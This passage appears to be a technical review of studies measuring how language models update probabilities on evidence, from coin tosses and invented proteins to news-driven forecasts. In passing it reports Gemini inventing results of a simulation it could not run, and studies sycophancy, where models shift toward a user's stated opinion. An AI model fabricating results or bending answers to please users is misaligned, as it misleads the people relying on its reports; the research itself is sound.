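Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed sequences of 100 tosses to seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, but the prompt said only that the bias was unknown. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is

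p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

so 15 heads in 20 tosses justify a credence of 16/22, or 73%. The researchers asked each model to predict the next flip by answering A or B, and read the token-level probabilities of the two letters. They asked again with the letters swapped and averaged the results, so that a preference for the letter A would cancel out.

By this measure, the smaller models often under-updated, staying too close to 50%, while the larger ones often over-updated, going too far towards 0% or 100%.

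The over-updating may come from the question, a problem that also arose with the flight recommendations Tsvilodub and colleagues studied. If a coin has a 73% chance of landing heads, the best prediction for every toss is heads, so a model with exactly the right credence could give "heads" a token probability near 100%. Asking how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses would avoid this, because the best answer is 73.

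In the second task, the model reads 50 film ratings from an unknown user, then has to infer which of four types the user belongs to and predict how that user would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues measure how far each answer is from the correct distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the distance falls from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rises from 28 to 53 for the rating. Their figures for all seven models give a rank correlation of −0.79 between the two distances, so models that do better on one question tend to do worse on the other.

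Sharp token probabilities could explain this too. Users of the same type give a film different ratings, so the correct distribution is spread out. A model that puts almost all its probability on one rating will be far from that distribution, even if the rating is the most common one. The comparison also favours the reference, which uses each type's full distribution of ratings, while the model is given only averages.

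The other two tasks have no calculable posterior. In one, the model judges who is at fault in a social conflict, and in the other, it judges how urgent a patient's symptoms are. When patients described their symptoms accurately, the larger models recognized emergencies and did better than the smallest ones on routine cases. But they often pushed intermediate cases towards the extremes, which resembles the coin results.

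Even when the correct posterior is known, a model can over-update by average size and under-update by gradient. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B's updates in poker were three to six times too large but correlated with the correct updates at only about 0.06. If the standard deviations in log-odds have the same ratio, the gradient of the model's updates against the correct ones would be only 0.2 to 0.4, whereas correct updates would give 1.

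### The amount of evidence behind a credence

In the two-bag example, anyone who starts at 50% should move to 90% after a red ball. For a coin of unknown bias, the correct update also depends on how many tosses produced the current credence.

Suppose one observer has seen 5 heads in 10 tosses of a coin and another has seen 50 in 100. If both initially considered all biases equally likely, then by Bayes' rule each observer's posterior for the coin's bias is a Beta distribution. Its parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one, and its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

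| | 5 heads in 10 tosses | 50 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the bias | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(51, 51) |
| Standard deviation | 14 points | 5 points |
| Credence that the next toss is heads | 50% | 50% |
| After one more head | 7/13 = 53.8% | 52/103 = 50.5% |
| After 16 more tosses with 12 heads | 18/28 = 64.3% | 63/118 = 53.4% |

Suppose a model raises its credence in heads from 50% to 53.8% after seeing one head. That update is correct if the model had already seen 10 tosses, but about eight times too large in log-odds if it had already seen 100.

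Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the number of new tosses it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they vary the share of heads in the old evidence and in m new tosses, and estimate how strongly the final answer depends on each. For a Bayesian who has seen n old tosses, the two slopes are n/(n + m + 2) and m/(n + m + 2), so

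weight = m × (slope on old evidence) / (slope on new evidence) = n

If a read-out compresses all probabilities towards 50% by the same proportion, both slopes shrink equally and the weight stays the same, but the update gradient changes.

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented 64 tosses either as a full record of the outcomes or as only the counts, which a Bayesian would treat identically. The models updated as if they had seen between 20 and 53 tosses when given the record, and between 9 and 151 when given the counts. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

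The weight also depended on whether the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability that the next toss is heads. A Bayesian's answers to the two questions would differ only in units. The table shows the weights for three of the models; the correct weight is 64 in every case.

| Model | Form of the 64 tosses | Weight when asked for expected heads in 100 | Weight when asked about the next toss |
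|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Record | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen3 32B | Summary | 128 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Record | 38 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Summary | 151 | 107 |
| Qwen3 235B | Record | 34 | 28 |
| Qwen3 235B | Summary | 100 | 32 |

After 64 old tosses, 16 new ones should get 20% of the weight. When Qwen3 235B has read a summary, it gives them 14% if researchers ask for the expected number of heads and 33% if they ask about the next toss. The same model, given the same evidence, therefore appears to under-update on the first question and over-update on the second.

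For the models they ran themselves, Li and colleagues also compared these estimates with the token-level probability that the next toss would be heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, this probability followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following it fully, but barely responded to a stated rate (0.01). When asked for the expected number of heads, the model followed stated rates but hardly responded to the record (0.02). A researcher who saw only the expected numbers would conclude that the model had ignored the 64 tosses.

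The format of the new evidence also affected updating. When 16 new outcomes were added on the same line as the old record, they did not affect Llama's probability for the next outcome. Giving new tosses as a count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as writing them out.

Li and colleagues think the models keep no running count of the evidence and instead recompute their estimate from the text each time. To test this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they altered the activations once, so that the model's prediction matched what a different record of tosses would have produced. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of this change remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen3, compared with 42% and 43% of the difference between real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place, so the new evidence removed it, not the extra text. But in Qwen3.8 27B, which has a different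 architecture, the artificial change lasted about as well as a real one, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

The problem largely disappeared when the models reasoned in writing. Three of them wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

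### The martingale test

A Bayesian can expect to change its credence but cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the correct credence in heads is 8/12, or 66.7%. Another head would raise it to 9/13 (69.2%), and a tail would lower it to 8/13 (61.5%). The Bayesian gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so its expected credence after the toss is

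2/3 × 69.2% + 1/3 × 61.5% = 66.7%

which is where it started. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. To test a model for this property, a researcher draws outcomes from the model's own predictions, adds them to the prompt and checks whether its average credence drifts. The test needs no outside reference posterior.

*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied this test to language models and found violations. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts that models violate the property but argues that they still process information optimally. Filbry and colleagues take this to mean that models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders of the evidence.

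The 2024 study used artificial tasks and had only samples from the model's predictions. *From Drift to Coherence* uses multiple-choice questions, so the token probabilities of the options give the whole distribution at every step. This removes the sampling error from each measurement, although the researchers still have to average over a limited number of sampled histories.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was told to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Because the model samples these answers from its own predictions, its average distribution should not change. But the average shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn separately from the ordinary prompt reduced the drift, as did training the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

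The accuracy figures cast doubt on the researchers' view that the settled distribution is the model's true belief, which it cannot express at first. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when the researchers used the answer frequencies from long lists. Starting the lists with five separately drawn answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The early drift might instead reflect how the model writes lists of letters, such as a tendency to avoid repetition. In either case, a study that measures credences repeatedly in one conversation needs a control conversation with the same number of answers and no evidence.

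A model can also pass the martingale test and still update by the wrong amount. Suppose that after 7 heads in 10 tosses, its credence that the next toss will land heads is 66.7%, and that this moves to 75% after a head and to 50% after a tail. Its expected credence is still 66.7%, so it passes, but its update after a head is more than three times the correct size in log-odds. These credences would be correct if the first ten tosses had instead been a single toss that landed heads.

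*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the related principle that rational agents cannot predict their own updates from their prior beliefs. A second language model read each tested model's written reasoning and assigned probabilities to the options the tested model was considering. The tested models overreacted to new data, and the first update seemed to replace most of their prior belief.

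### Invented proteins and twenty questions

Filbry and colleagues tested updating on harder problems with two guessing games. In one, ProteinWorld, the prompt gives a prior over invented proteins and the probability distributions of their attributes. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and writes out a posterior over all the proteins. In one example with four equally likely proteins, a single measurement of −1.47 gives a correct posterior of 96.7% for a protein called Xylocorein, 3.3% for Nebulase and almost nothing for the other two. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. The measurement is about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so the natural log odds between the two should have shifted by 3.37, but the model's shifted by only 0.59. With reasoning on, it gave exactly the correct figures.

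The models did not generally under-update, though. Without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. Filbry and colleagues' main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not distinguish too much from too little. For example, if the prior is 50% and the correct posterior is 90%, a stated posterior of 75% is under-updating and one of 97.7% is over-updating, but both have a divergence of about 0.07.

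In ProteinWorld, the models' posteriors came close to the correct ones with reasoning, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. This supports the view that reasoning itself helps, because the models wrote out their probabilities both with and without it. In twenty questions, adding reasoning also changed the read-out from token-level to verbalized probabilities.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so the solver has to approximate it by simulation. The table shows one example for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where each protein had a prior of 25%.

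| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

The evidence should barely have changed the credence in Somatoplexin. With reasoning only, Gemini described a simulation that it could not run, made up the results and raised this credence to 84.7%. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled the protein out. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and its credence in every protein was within 1.4 percentage points of the correct posterior. All four columns use a written distribution as the read-out, so these differences come from how the model worked out its answer.

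In the other game, twenty questions, the model must identify an animal. Filbry and colleagues compute the expected posterior from the model's own judgments, by asking it for the probability of each answer given each animal and multiplying these probabilities. They compare this reference with a second set of judgments, in which the model rates how well each animal fits all the answers so far. A reference built from ten answers compounds the errors in ten judgments, so a growing divergence could come from the reference as well as from the model's overall judgment.

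None of the models stayed consistent for long without reasoning. In both games, they ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning reduced the gap, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* also used the game of twenty questions, tracked the log-probability of the true answer, and found that Qwen3 models struggle to update. This method shows whether a model is getting closer to the truth, but not how much it should have updated after each question.

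### One conversation or two

Before they ran these games, Filbry and colleagues checked whether models give consistent probabilities for related events. They asked three models about political and economic forecasts, either in separate conversations or one after another in the same one. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements:

- An event and its negation should add up to 100%.
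- A harder condition should not be more probable than an easier one.
- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

In separate conversations, the models broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

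These rates may exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted even tiny deviations as violations and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some violations could be random variation between replies. The descriptions in one pair are also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down. Consistency within one conversation is easy to achieve, because a model that has just written 50% for an event can subtract it from 100% to answer the question about its negation.

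Wording matters for measuring updating because many studies elicit the prior and the posterior in separate conversations. Gemini gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and a 10% chance that the toll would "reach four figures". The two answers differ by 1.28 in log-odds without any new evidence, which is more than half the change that a red ball justifies. Keeping the wording fixed and averaging over several conversations would remove most of this noise. Asking for both credences in one conversation would also reduce it, but the first answer would influence the second.

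### Stating a posterior or computing it from parts

Like Atwell and colleagues, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that models state with those computed from their own priors and likelihoods. The two agreed closely for GPT-4o and Claude in a task from an earlier study of human judgment. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. An infinite likelihood ratio makes the computed posterior 100% whatever the prior. Most stated posteriors were 95% or higher, so the stated and computed posteriors could hardly differ much.

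In a broader study, Chen and colleagues compared models' posteriors with the product of the models' own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, according to Filbry and colleagues. Their measure, the information processing gap, is the deviation from a Bayesian update. A program that multiplies the model's own numbers has no gap by construction, but the models' heuristic updates often gave better results on the task than the program did.

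This can happen because Bayes' rule can give a wrong posterior when its inputs are wrong. Suppose two people report that the ball drawn from the bag was red, but both saw the same single draw. The second report adds nothing, so the correct posterior is still 90%. A model that rates each report separately might give both a likelihood ratio of 9. A program that treats the reports as independent would multiply these to get 81, and a posterior of 98.8%. If the model states 92% when asked directly, its answer differs from the posterior computed from its own likelihoods but is much closer to the correct one. Its log-odds have moved by 2.44, which is under-updating when measured against the computed posterior (a gradient of 0.56) and slight over-updating when measured against the correct one (1.11).

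Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the models' assumptions about the world, but the separate answers may also leave out information that the models could use. In the example, a model might account for the overlap between the reports when given them together, but it can't express that overlap when rating them one at a time. The posterior computed from those ratings would then be worse because of how the researcher elicited them.

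How well the direct method works also depends on the model. In BED-LLM, a method for playing twenty questions, the model supplies only the answer to a given question for a given animal, and a program does the rest of the calculation. BED-LLM outperformed the direct method with earlier models. When Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three recent reasoning models, the models guessed the animal about as accurately as with BED-LLM, and sometimes more accurately, when they did all the updating themselves.

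## Forecasts revised after news

No formula gives the correct posterior for most questions about politics, business or technology, so *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares models with people. Its framework, EvolveCast, first posted in September 2025, matches 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news articles to make 1,613 question-and-news pairs. Changes in the models' forecasts are then compared with changes in the Metaculus community's forecast.

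The study used new comments on each question to identify moments when news might have arrived. For each comment, it selected the article from the preceding week that was closest in meaning. Each model made one forecast dated to the day of the question, without news, and another dated to the day of the article, with the article's headline in the prompt.

The models are small. Three are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, meaning DeepSeek trained them to imitate that much larger model's written reasoning. The others are the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that DeepSeek trained to make the distillations.

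### Two read-outs with nearly the same result

For the first read-out, the model scores the event from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), and the researchers rescale the score to between 0 and 1. For the second, the model answers "Yes" or "No", and they average the probabilities of the tokens it generated. They label each change in the model's number and in the crowd's as up, down or still. The table shows how often the two labels match.

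| Model | Stated score | Token-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, Qwen 1.5B | 0.253 | 0.246 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 0.353 | 0.344 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.260 | 0.255 |
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 0.336 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.214 |

The two read-outs differ by less than 0.01 for each of the six models and rank them in the same order. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are "systematically underresponsive" and that neither read-out is clearly better.

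However, four of the six models match the crowd less than a third of the time on both read-outs, which is worse than picking one of the three labels at random.

Similar totals can also come from opposite mistakes. With stated scores, the three distilled models often changed their forecasts when the crowd's had not changed, but with token-based confidence, the smallest of them too often left its forecast unchanged.

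### Asking for the direction

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it the same, which requires no subtraction. The Llama distillation matched the crowd 49% of the time, up from 34% with stated scores, and the 7B Qwen distillation matched it 47% of the time, up from 35%. Both chose "still" (leave it the same) too often, but that alone cannot explain the gain. The Llama distillation had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the three labels, of 0.47, while a model that always answered "still" and was right 49% of the time would score about 0.32.

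Noise is one likely reason subtraction does worse. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the same Qwen2.5-7B forecaster twice on the same questions with different random seeds. The two forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average and fell on opposite sides of 50% for 12% of the questions, although no news had arrived between the runs.

If these differences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 7.5 points. News that should raise a forecast by 3 points would then appear to lower it about a third of the time, compared with 9% of the time for news that should raise it by 10 points. Noise also makes a correct "still" less likely, because with stated scores a random one-point change on the ten-point scale counts as a move.

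Averaging ten forecasts before the news and ten after it would cut the error rate for the 3-point update from about 34% to 10%. It would also test the explanation. If agreement stayed near 0.34, the direction question would be doing better for another reason, perhaps because it is easier.

However, the direction question can't replace asking for a probability. A model that would raise its forecast by 1 point and one that would raise it by 40 both answer "up", so the 49% doesn't measure whether models update by the right amount.

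### Did the models move too little?

EvolveCast mainly measures the size of a model's updates by the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's. If the crowd moves 15 percentage points, a model that moves 5 and a model that moves 25 both have a squared error of 0.01.

For the Llama distillation's stated scores, the average is 0.0237, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 points. Yuan and colleagues do not report how far the crowd typically moved, so the gap could have different explanations. If the crowd's typical move was also 15 points, a model that never changed its forecast would have about the same error, which would be under-updating. If the crowd's typical move was only 5 points, the model's own moves must have been at least 10 points, which would be over-updating or moving in the wrong direction.

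The human reference has a problem of its own, because it is not the crowd's probability. Yuan and colleagues transform it with the formula

h = σ(ln(P / 0.5) / ln 2)

where P is the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. When the crowd goes from 50% to 90%, h goes from 0.50 to 0.70. When the crowd goes from 50% to 10%, h goes from 0.50 to 0.09. Even certainty gives only 0.73.

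A model that copied the crowd from 50% to 90% would therefore seem to have moved twice as far as it should, while one that stopped at 70% would match the reference. If the crowd instead fell from 50% to 10%, a model that copied it would look almost right. The formula shrinks moves between any two probabilities above about 33%, so it tends to hide under-updating there. Between about 6% and 33%, it stretches moves by up to 22%.

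The formula comes from the benchmark introduced in *FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), which used it to score the accuracy of the crowd's final forecast. P therefore refers to the correct outcome, which causes a problem when the formula is used to measure updating. If the event did not happen, P is the probability of "No", so h rises when the crowd becomes more doubtful about the event. A model that also became more doubtful would lower its probability of "Yes", and the scoring, taken literally, would count this as disagreement with the crowd.

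The token-based measure has a similar flaw. As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, it measures the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine of which are formatting with a probability near 1. Before the news, the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.6, so the average token probability is 0.96. Afterwards it answers "No" with a probability of 0.9, and the average is 0.99. The measured confidence has risen by 0.03, although the model's credence in the event has fallen from about 60% to 10%.

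That rise of 0.03 would count as "still", because Yuan and colleagues ignore changes below 0.05 for token-based confidence, though they count every change in stated scores. They apply the same rules to the crowd's changes, so the correct label can differ between the two read-outs. If the crowd goes from 50% to 53%, h rises by 0.02, which is "up" for stated scores and "still" for token-based confidence. Once the crowd has reached 85%, even a rise to 100% would count as "still" for token-based confidence.

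The 10-point scale has the opposite problem. If news shifts a model's credence by 3 percentage points, the model will usually have to repeat its earlier score, and this rounding looks like a failure to respond.

One of their additional tests comes closer to an independent check. They sampled several answers, grouped them into "Yes" and "No", and divided the total confidence in the "Yes" group by the total for both. If the answers have similar average token probabilities, the result is close to the share of sampled answers that were "Yes". For the 1.5B distillation, the grouped measure matched the crowd's direction 24.7% of the time, against 25.2% without grouping. This suggests that the flaw in the token-based measure does not explain the low agreement, at least for the smallest model.

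The crowd also knew more than the models did. Its change is measured from the question's date to the article's date, and each question has about eight articles. Suppose eight independent and equally informative articles move the crowd from 50% to 69%. A model that reads only the last article should go from 50% to 52.5%, an eighth of the crowd's move in log-odds. Compared with the crowd, it would seem to under-update badly.

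Yuan and colleagues partly address this by giving the distilled models every article up to that date. Directional agreement did not improve, and for the Llama distillation it fell from 34% to 30%. The larger models also predicted more rises when the crowd's forecast had not changed, which looks more like over-reaction.

The best evidence of under-response is that the larger models favor "still" when asked about direction. This is evidence that they missed updates, not that their updates were too small. The published figures do not establish that the models' probabilities moved less than they should have. The two read-outs agree, but this adds little support because both rely on the same transformed reference and neither comparison measures signed size.

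### The crowd as a reference posterior

Yuan and colleagues use the crowd instead of the actual outcome because an outcome is always 0 or 1. If the news justifies 60%, a forecast of 100% is a mistake even if the event happens.

This argument is good for a single question but weaker for many. For events with a 60% chance of happening, always forecasting 100% gives an average squared error of 0.40, while forecasting 60% gives 0.24. With enough questions, scoring forecasts against outcomes therefore penalizes unjustified certainty, and it does not depend on the crowd being right.

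The case for the crowd's accuracy is also weaker than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues cite Metaculus's record, in which about half of the observed frequencies fall inside the 90% interval around perfect calibration. If the crowd were perfectly calibrated, about 90% of them would. The misses may be small, but this figure is not evidence that the crowd is a near-perfect reference.

The crowd is harder to defend as a reference when models forecast as well as it does. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, found that the best three of eight recent agents scored slightly better than the market on 54 questions linked to Polymarket, a prediction market. If such an agent revises its forecast less than the market does after a news story, the market, rather than the agent, may have moved by the wrong amount.

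Researchers can test whether a model updates too little or too much by comparing its revised forecasts with outcomes. Suppose a model raises 1,000 forecasts from 50% to 60%. If 700 of the events happen, the revisions were too small, and if 550 happen, they were too large. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a version of this test for numerical series, in which a forecaster overreacts if its forecasts tend to be too high after upward revisions.

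*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) showed models successive values of a series and measured how persistent their forecasts implied the series was. The large advanced models were close to the true persistence. The smaller ones, like people, assumed too much persistence and so gave the latest value too much weight. This error is in the opposite direction from the one EvolveCast found in small models, though these forecasts were stated predictions of numbers, not credences in events.

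Noise can also make a rational agent appear to overreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* compares how far beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls, which should be equal on average for a Bayesian. Independent noise with variance σ² in each reading adds 2σ² to the squared movement at every step. With the noise that Lu and Zhang measured, a forecaster whose credence never changed would show as much squared movement per step as one whose credence really moved 7.5 points each time. The same noise that made EvolveCast's models miss the direction would make them appear to overreact on this test.

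Lu and Zhang also found a systematic shift towards "Yes". On 500 resolved questions, adding retrieved news raised the average forecast of their Qwen2.5-7B model from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. The squared error rose from 0.159 to 0.250. The model is of the same family and size as one of EvolveCast's. In a before-and-after comparison, such a shift would count as a response to whatever the article reported.

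### Revision in newer models

Studies of larger and more recent models mostly use verbalized probabilities, and none of those below compares its results with another read-out.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day. Agents could search the articles published so far and revise their stated probabilities on 330 questions whenever they chose. On a market about Nepal's next prime minister, GPT 5.5 revised its forecast shortly after Polymarket traders did, a delay that Goel and colleagues attribute partly to missing social media posts. Comparing the two forecasts on a single day, before the model has caught up, can make such a delay look like under-updating. On some other markets, including one on the Super Bowl, GPT 5.5 moved before the traders did.

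Goel and colleagues then gave every agent the initial forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them, but after three months every agent still scored worse than it would have by making no forecasts. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents revised poor forecasts too little, though the score does not measure the size of each revision.

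Another comparison is harder to interpret. GPT 5.5's top answer was right 24.8% of the time when the model revised its forecasts throughout the simulation, and 31.2% when it answered each question afresh one day before the result. In the simulation, the model may have adjusted its earlier forecasts too little, or it may not have revisited every question because it had hundreds to manage.

In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to research every question again at each date. They either started afresh or received a notebook with their earlier assessment. GPT-5.5 was right 57.7% of the time in both conditions. The questions and tools differ from FutureSim's, but the result suggests that much of the gap in FutureSim came from questions the agent neglected, not from the influence of its earlier forecasts.

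Across their 12 models, the average squared error was 0.670 for early forecasts and 0.606 for late ones. The market's error fell from 0.597 to 0.438, a drop two and a half times as large. These errors alone cannot show that the agents updated too little, and Ye and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Agents that overreacted to weak stories would also improve slowly, and the traders may have had information that was not in the news archive. The choice of dates also favoured days on which the market had moved sharply. The study records the agents' and the market's probabilities on the same dates, so someone could calculate an update gradient from its data, with the market as the reference.

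Two other sources report caution in single forecasts, not in revisions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models stated less extreme probabilities than the market, even with market data in the prompt, especially when the market was nearly certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely than Claude Sonnet 4. If models compressed their forecasts in the same way before and after news, the update gradient would be lower.

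FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a case, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, in which the compression seems to happen between the reasoning and the number. The model had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22, got 1.34 million, called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. An estimate so close to the threshold justified perhaps only a little over 50%, but a researcher who inferred the credence from the calculation would still have put it above 50%, while one who recorded the stated number would have put it at 25%.

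## Reactions to someone else's opinion: when over-updating depends on the read-out

When a user writes "I believe they will reach a deal", a model may treat the opinion as evidence, since the user may know something, or it may agree just to please the user. Atwell and colleagues built BASIL to separate these two reactions. The first version (2025) tested four small open models. The 2026 revision tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two fine-tuned versions of Llama. The models judged how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people would find a behaviour socially acceptable.

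### A reference made from the model's own numbers

In one of the conversations, two people are dividing up a set of items. The hypothesis is that they will reach a deal, and the evidence is that both are willing to compromise. Suppose a model gives the deal a prior of 40%. It puts the probability of a willingness to compromise at 60% if there is a deal and 20% if there isn't. The reference posterior is then

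(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 = 67%

The researchers ask for the model's posterior under three conditions:

- Neutral: suppose both speakers are willing to compromise.
- Third-party opinion: Maria believes they will reach a deal because both are willing to compromise.
- User opinion: I believe they will reach a deal because both are willing to compromise.

The change from the neutral condition to Maria's opinion measures the effect of anyone's opinion, and the change from Maria's opinion to the user's measures what the user's identity adds. The second comparison matters because the reference has no term for the opinion itself. If Maria knows the speakers well, her opinion could justify a credence above 67%, but BASIL would count the extra movement as error. It would treat the user's opinion the same way, so comparing the two opinions is fairer than comparing either with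 the reference, although a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

Every opinion in BASIL favours the hypothesis, so the results can't separate sycophancy from the upward lean that a longer prompt can cause.

The likelihoods are the weakest part of the reference. In the social acceptability task the evidence is the country, so the model has to estimate, for example, the probability that an acceptable action took place in Egypt. Sensible answers are around 1%. A model that answers in whole percentages might give 2% and 1% for the two likelihoods, a ratio of 2. It might also give 1% and 0%, which makes the reference 100% whatever the prior. Across the revised experiments, 16.7% of the reference posteriors were exactly 0 or 1. Another 6.3% were undefined because the model's own numbers gave the evidence zero probability, and Atwell and colleagues dropped those cases.

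The priors were poor too. With all three of BASIL's read-outs, the raw priors had a higher average squared error than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Atwell and colleagues therefore recalibrated the priors against known outcomes and multiplied the odds of each posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior. This reduced the average gap between the models' posteriors and the references, but it can't have made the updates more Bayesian. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 60% when its own likelihood ratio is 3, so the reference is 75%. If recalibration lowers the prior to 10%, the reference becomes 25% and the adjusted posterior 14%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 11, but the update gradient stays at 0.37, because the odds still rise by a factor of 1.5 and the likelihood ratio is still 3.

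### One statement, five statements or a predicted frequency

BASIL uses three verbalized read-outs. The model states one probability, states five that the researchers average, or predicts how many times out of ten it would say that the hypothesis is true. In the neutral condition, the average Bayesian error, the typical distance between the model's posterior and its reference, was 0.306 with one statement, 0.313 with the average of five and 0.430 with the predicted frequency. Averaging made almost no difference, so random variation between replies is probably not the main source of the error.

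The higher error of the predicted frequency is harder to interpret, because the reference for each read-out is calculated from that read-out's own answers. A model that thinks one of the likelihoods is 5% has to answer 0 or 1, because the predicted frequency is a whole number out of ten. In the example above, replacing the 20% with 5% gives a reference of 89%, but an answer of 1 gives 80% and 0 gives 100%. The question is also ambiguous in the same way as predicting the next coin toss. A model with a credence of 67% in a deal might say "deal" every time, so ten out of ten could be an accurate prediction of its replies.

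In the conversation task, some of the differences between read-outs may also come from the wording of the prompts. The single-statement prompt mentions the speakers' willingness to compromise only as the reason for the opinion, while the predicted-frequency prompt first presents it as known and then adds the opinion.

In the first version, the predicted frequency had the lower error before the user's opinion entered the prompt, averaging 0.22 across the four models against 0.24 with one stated probability. The two versions used different models and built the reference differently, so it's unclear why their results differ. The ranking of models also depended on the read-out. Phi 4 had a lower error than Llama 3.1 8B with stated probabilities (0.185 against 0.215), but a slightly higher one with predicted frequencies (0.167 against 0.158). In the revision, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 swap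 places in the same way.

The next table shows how far the user's opinion moved the posterior in the revised experiments, in log-odds before recalibration. Atwell and colleagues describe this shift as the change from the third-party condition, although their formula uses the symbol for the neutral posterior.

| Model | One statement | Average of five | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.16 | +0.48 | −0.80 |
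| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.55 | +0.46 | +1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Phi 4 14B | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.40 | +0.56 | +0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.28 |

Llama 3.2 1B is the most sycophantic of the six models when asked for a percentage, but it moves away from the user's opinion when measured by how often it would say yes. For Mistral, the size of the effect drops from 0.64 to nothing. Another of the researchers' measures, the relative change in the posterior, also reverses direction for Mistral, rising 21% with one statement and falling 11% with the predicted frequency. The same reversal appeared in the first version, where the user's opinion raised Mistral's average stated posterior from 0.655 to 0.720 and lowered its predicted frequency from 0.631 to 0.571. Both changes were statistically significant, so the reversal is hard to dismiss as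 an accident of one experiment.

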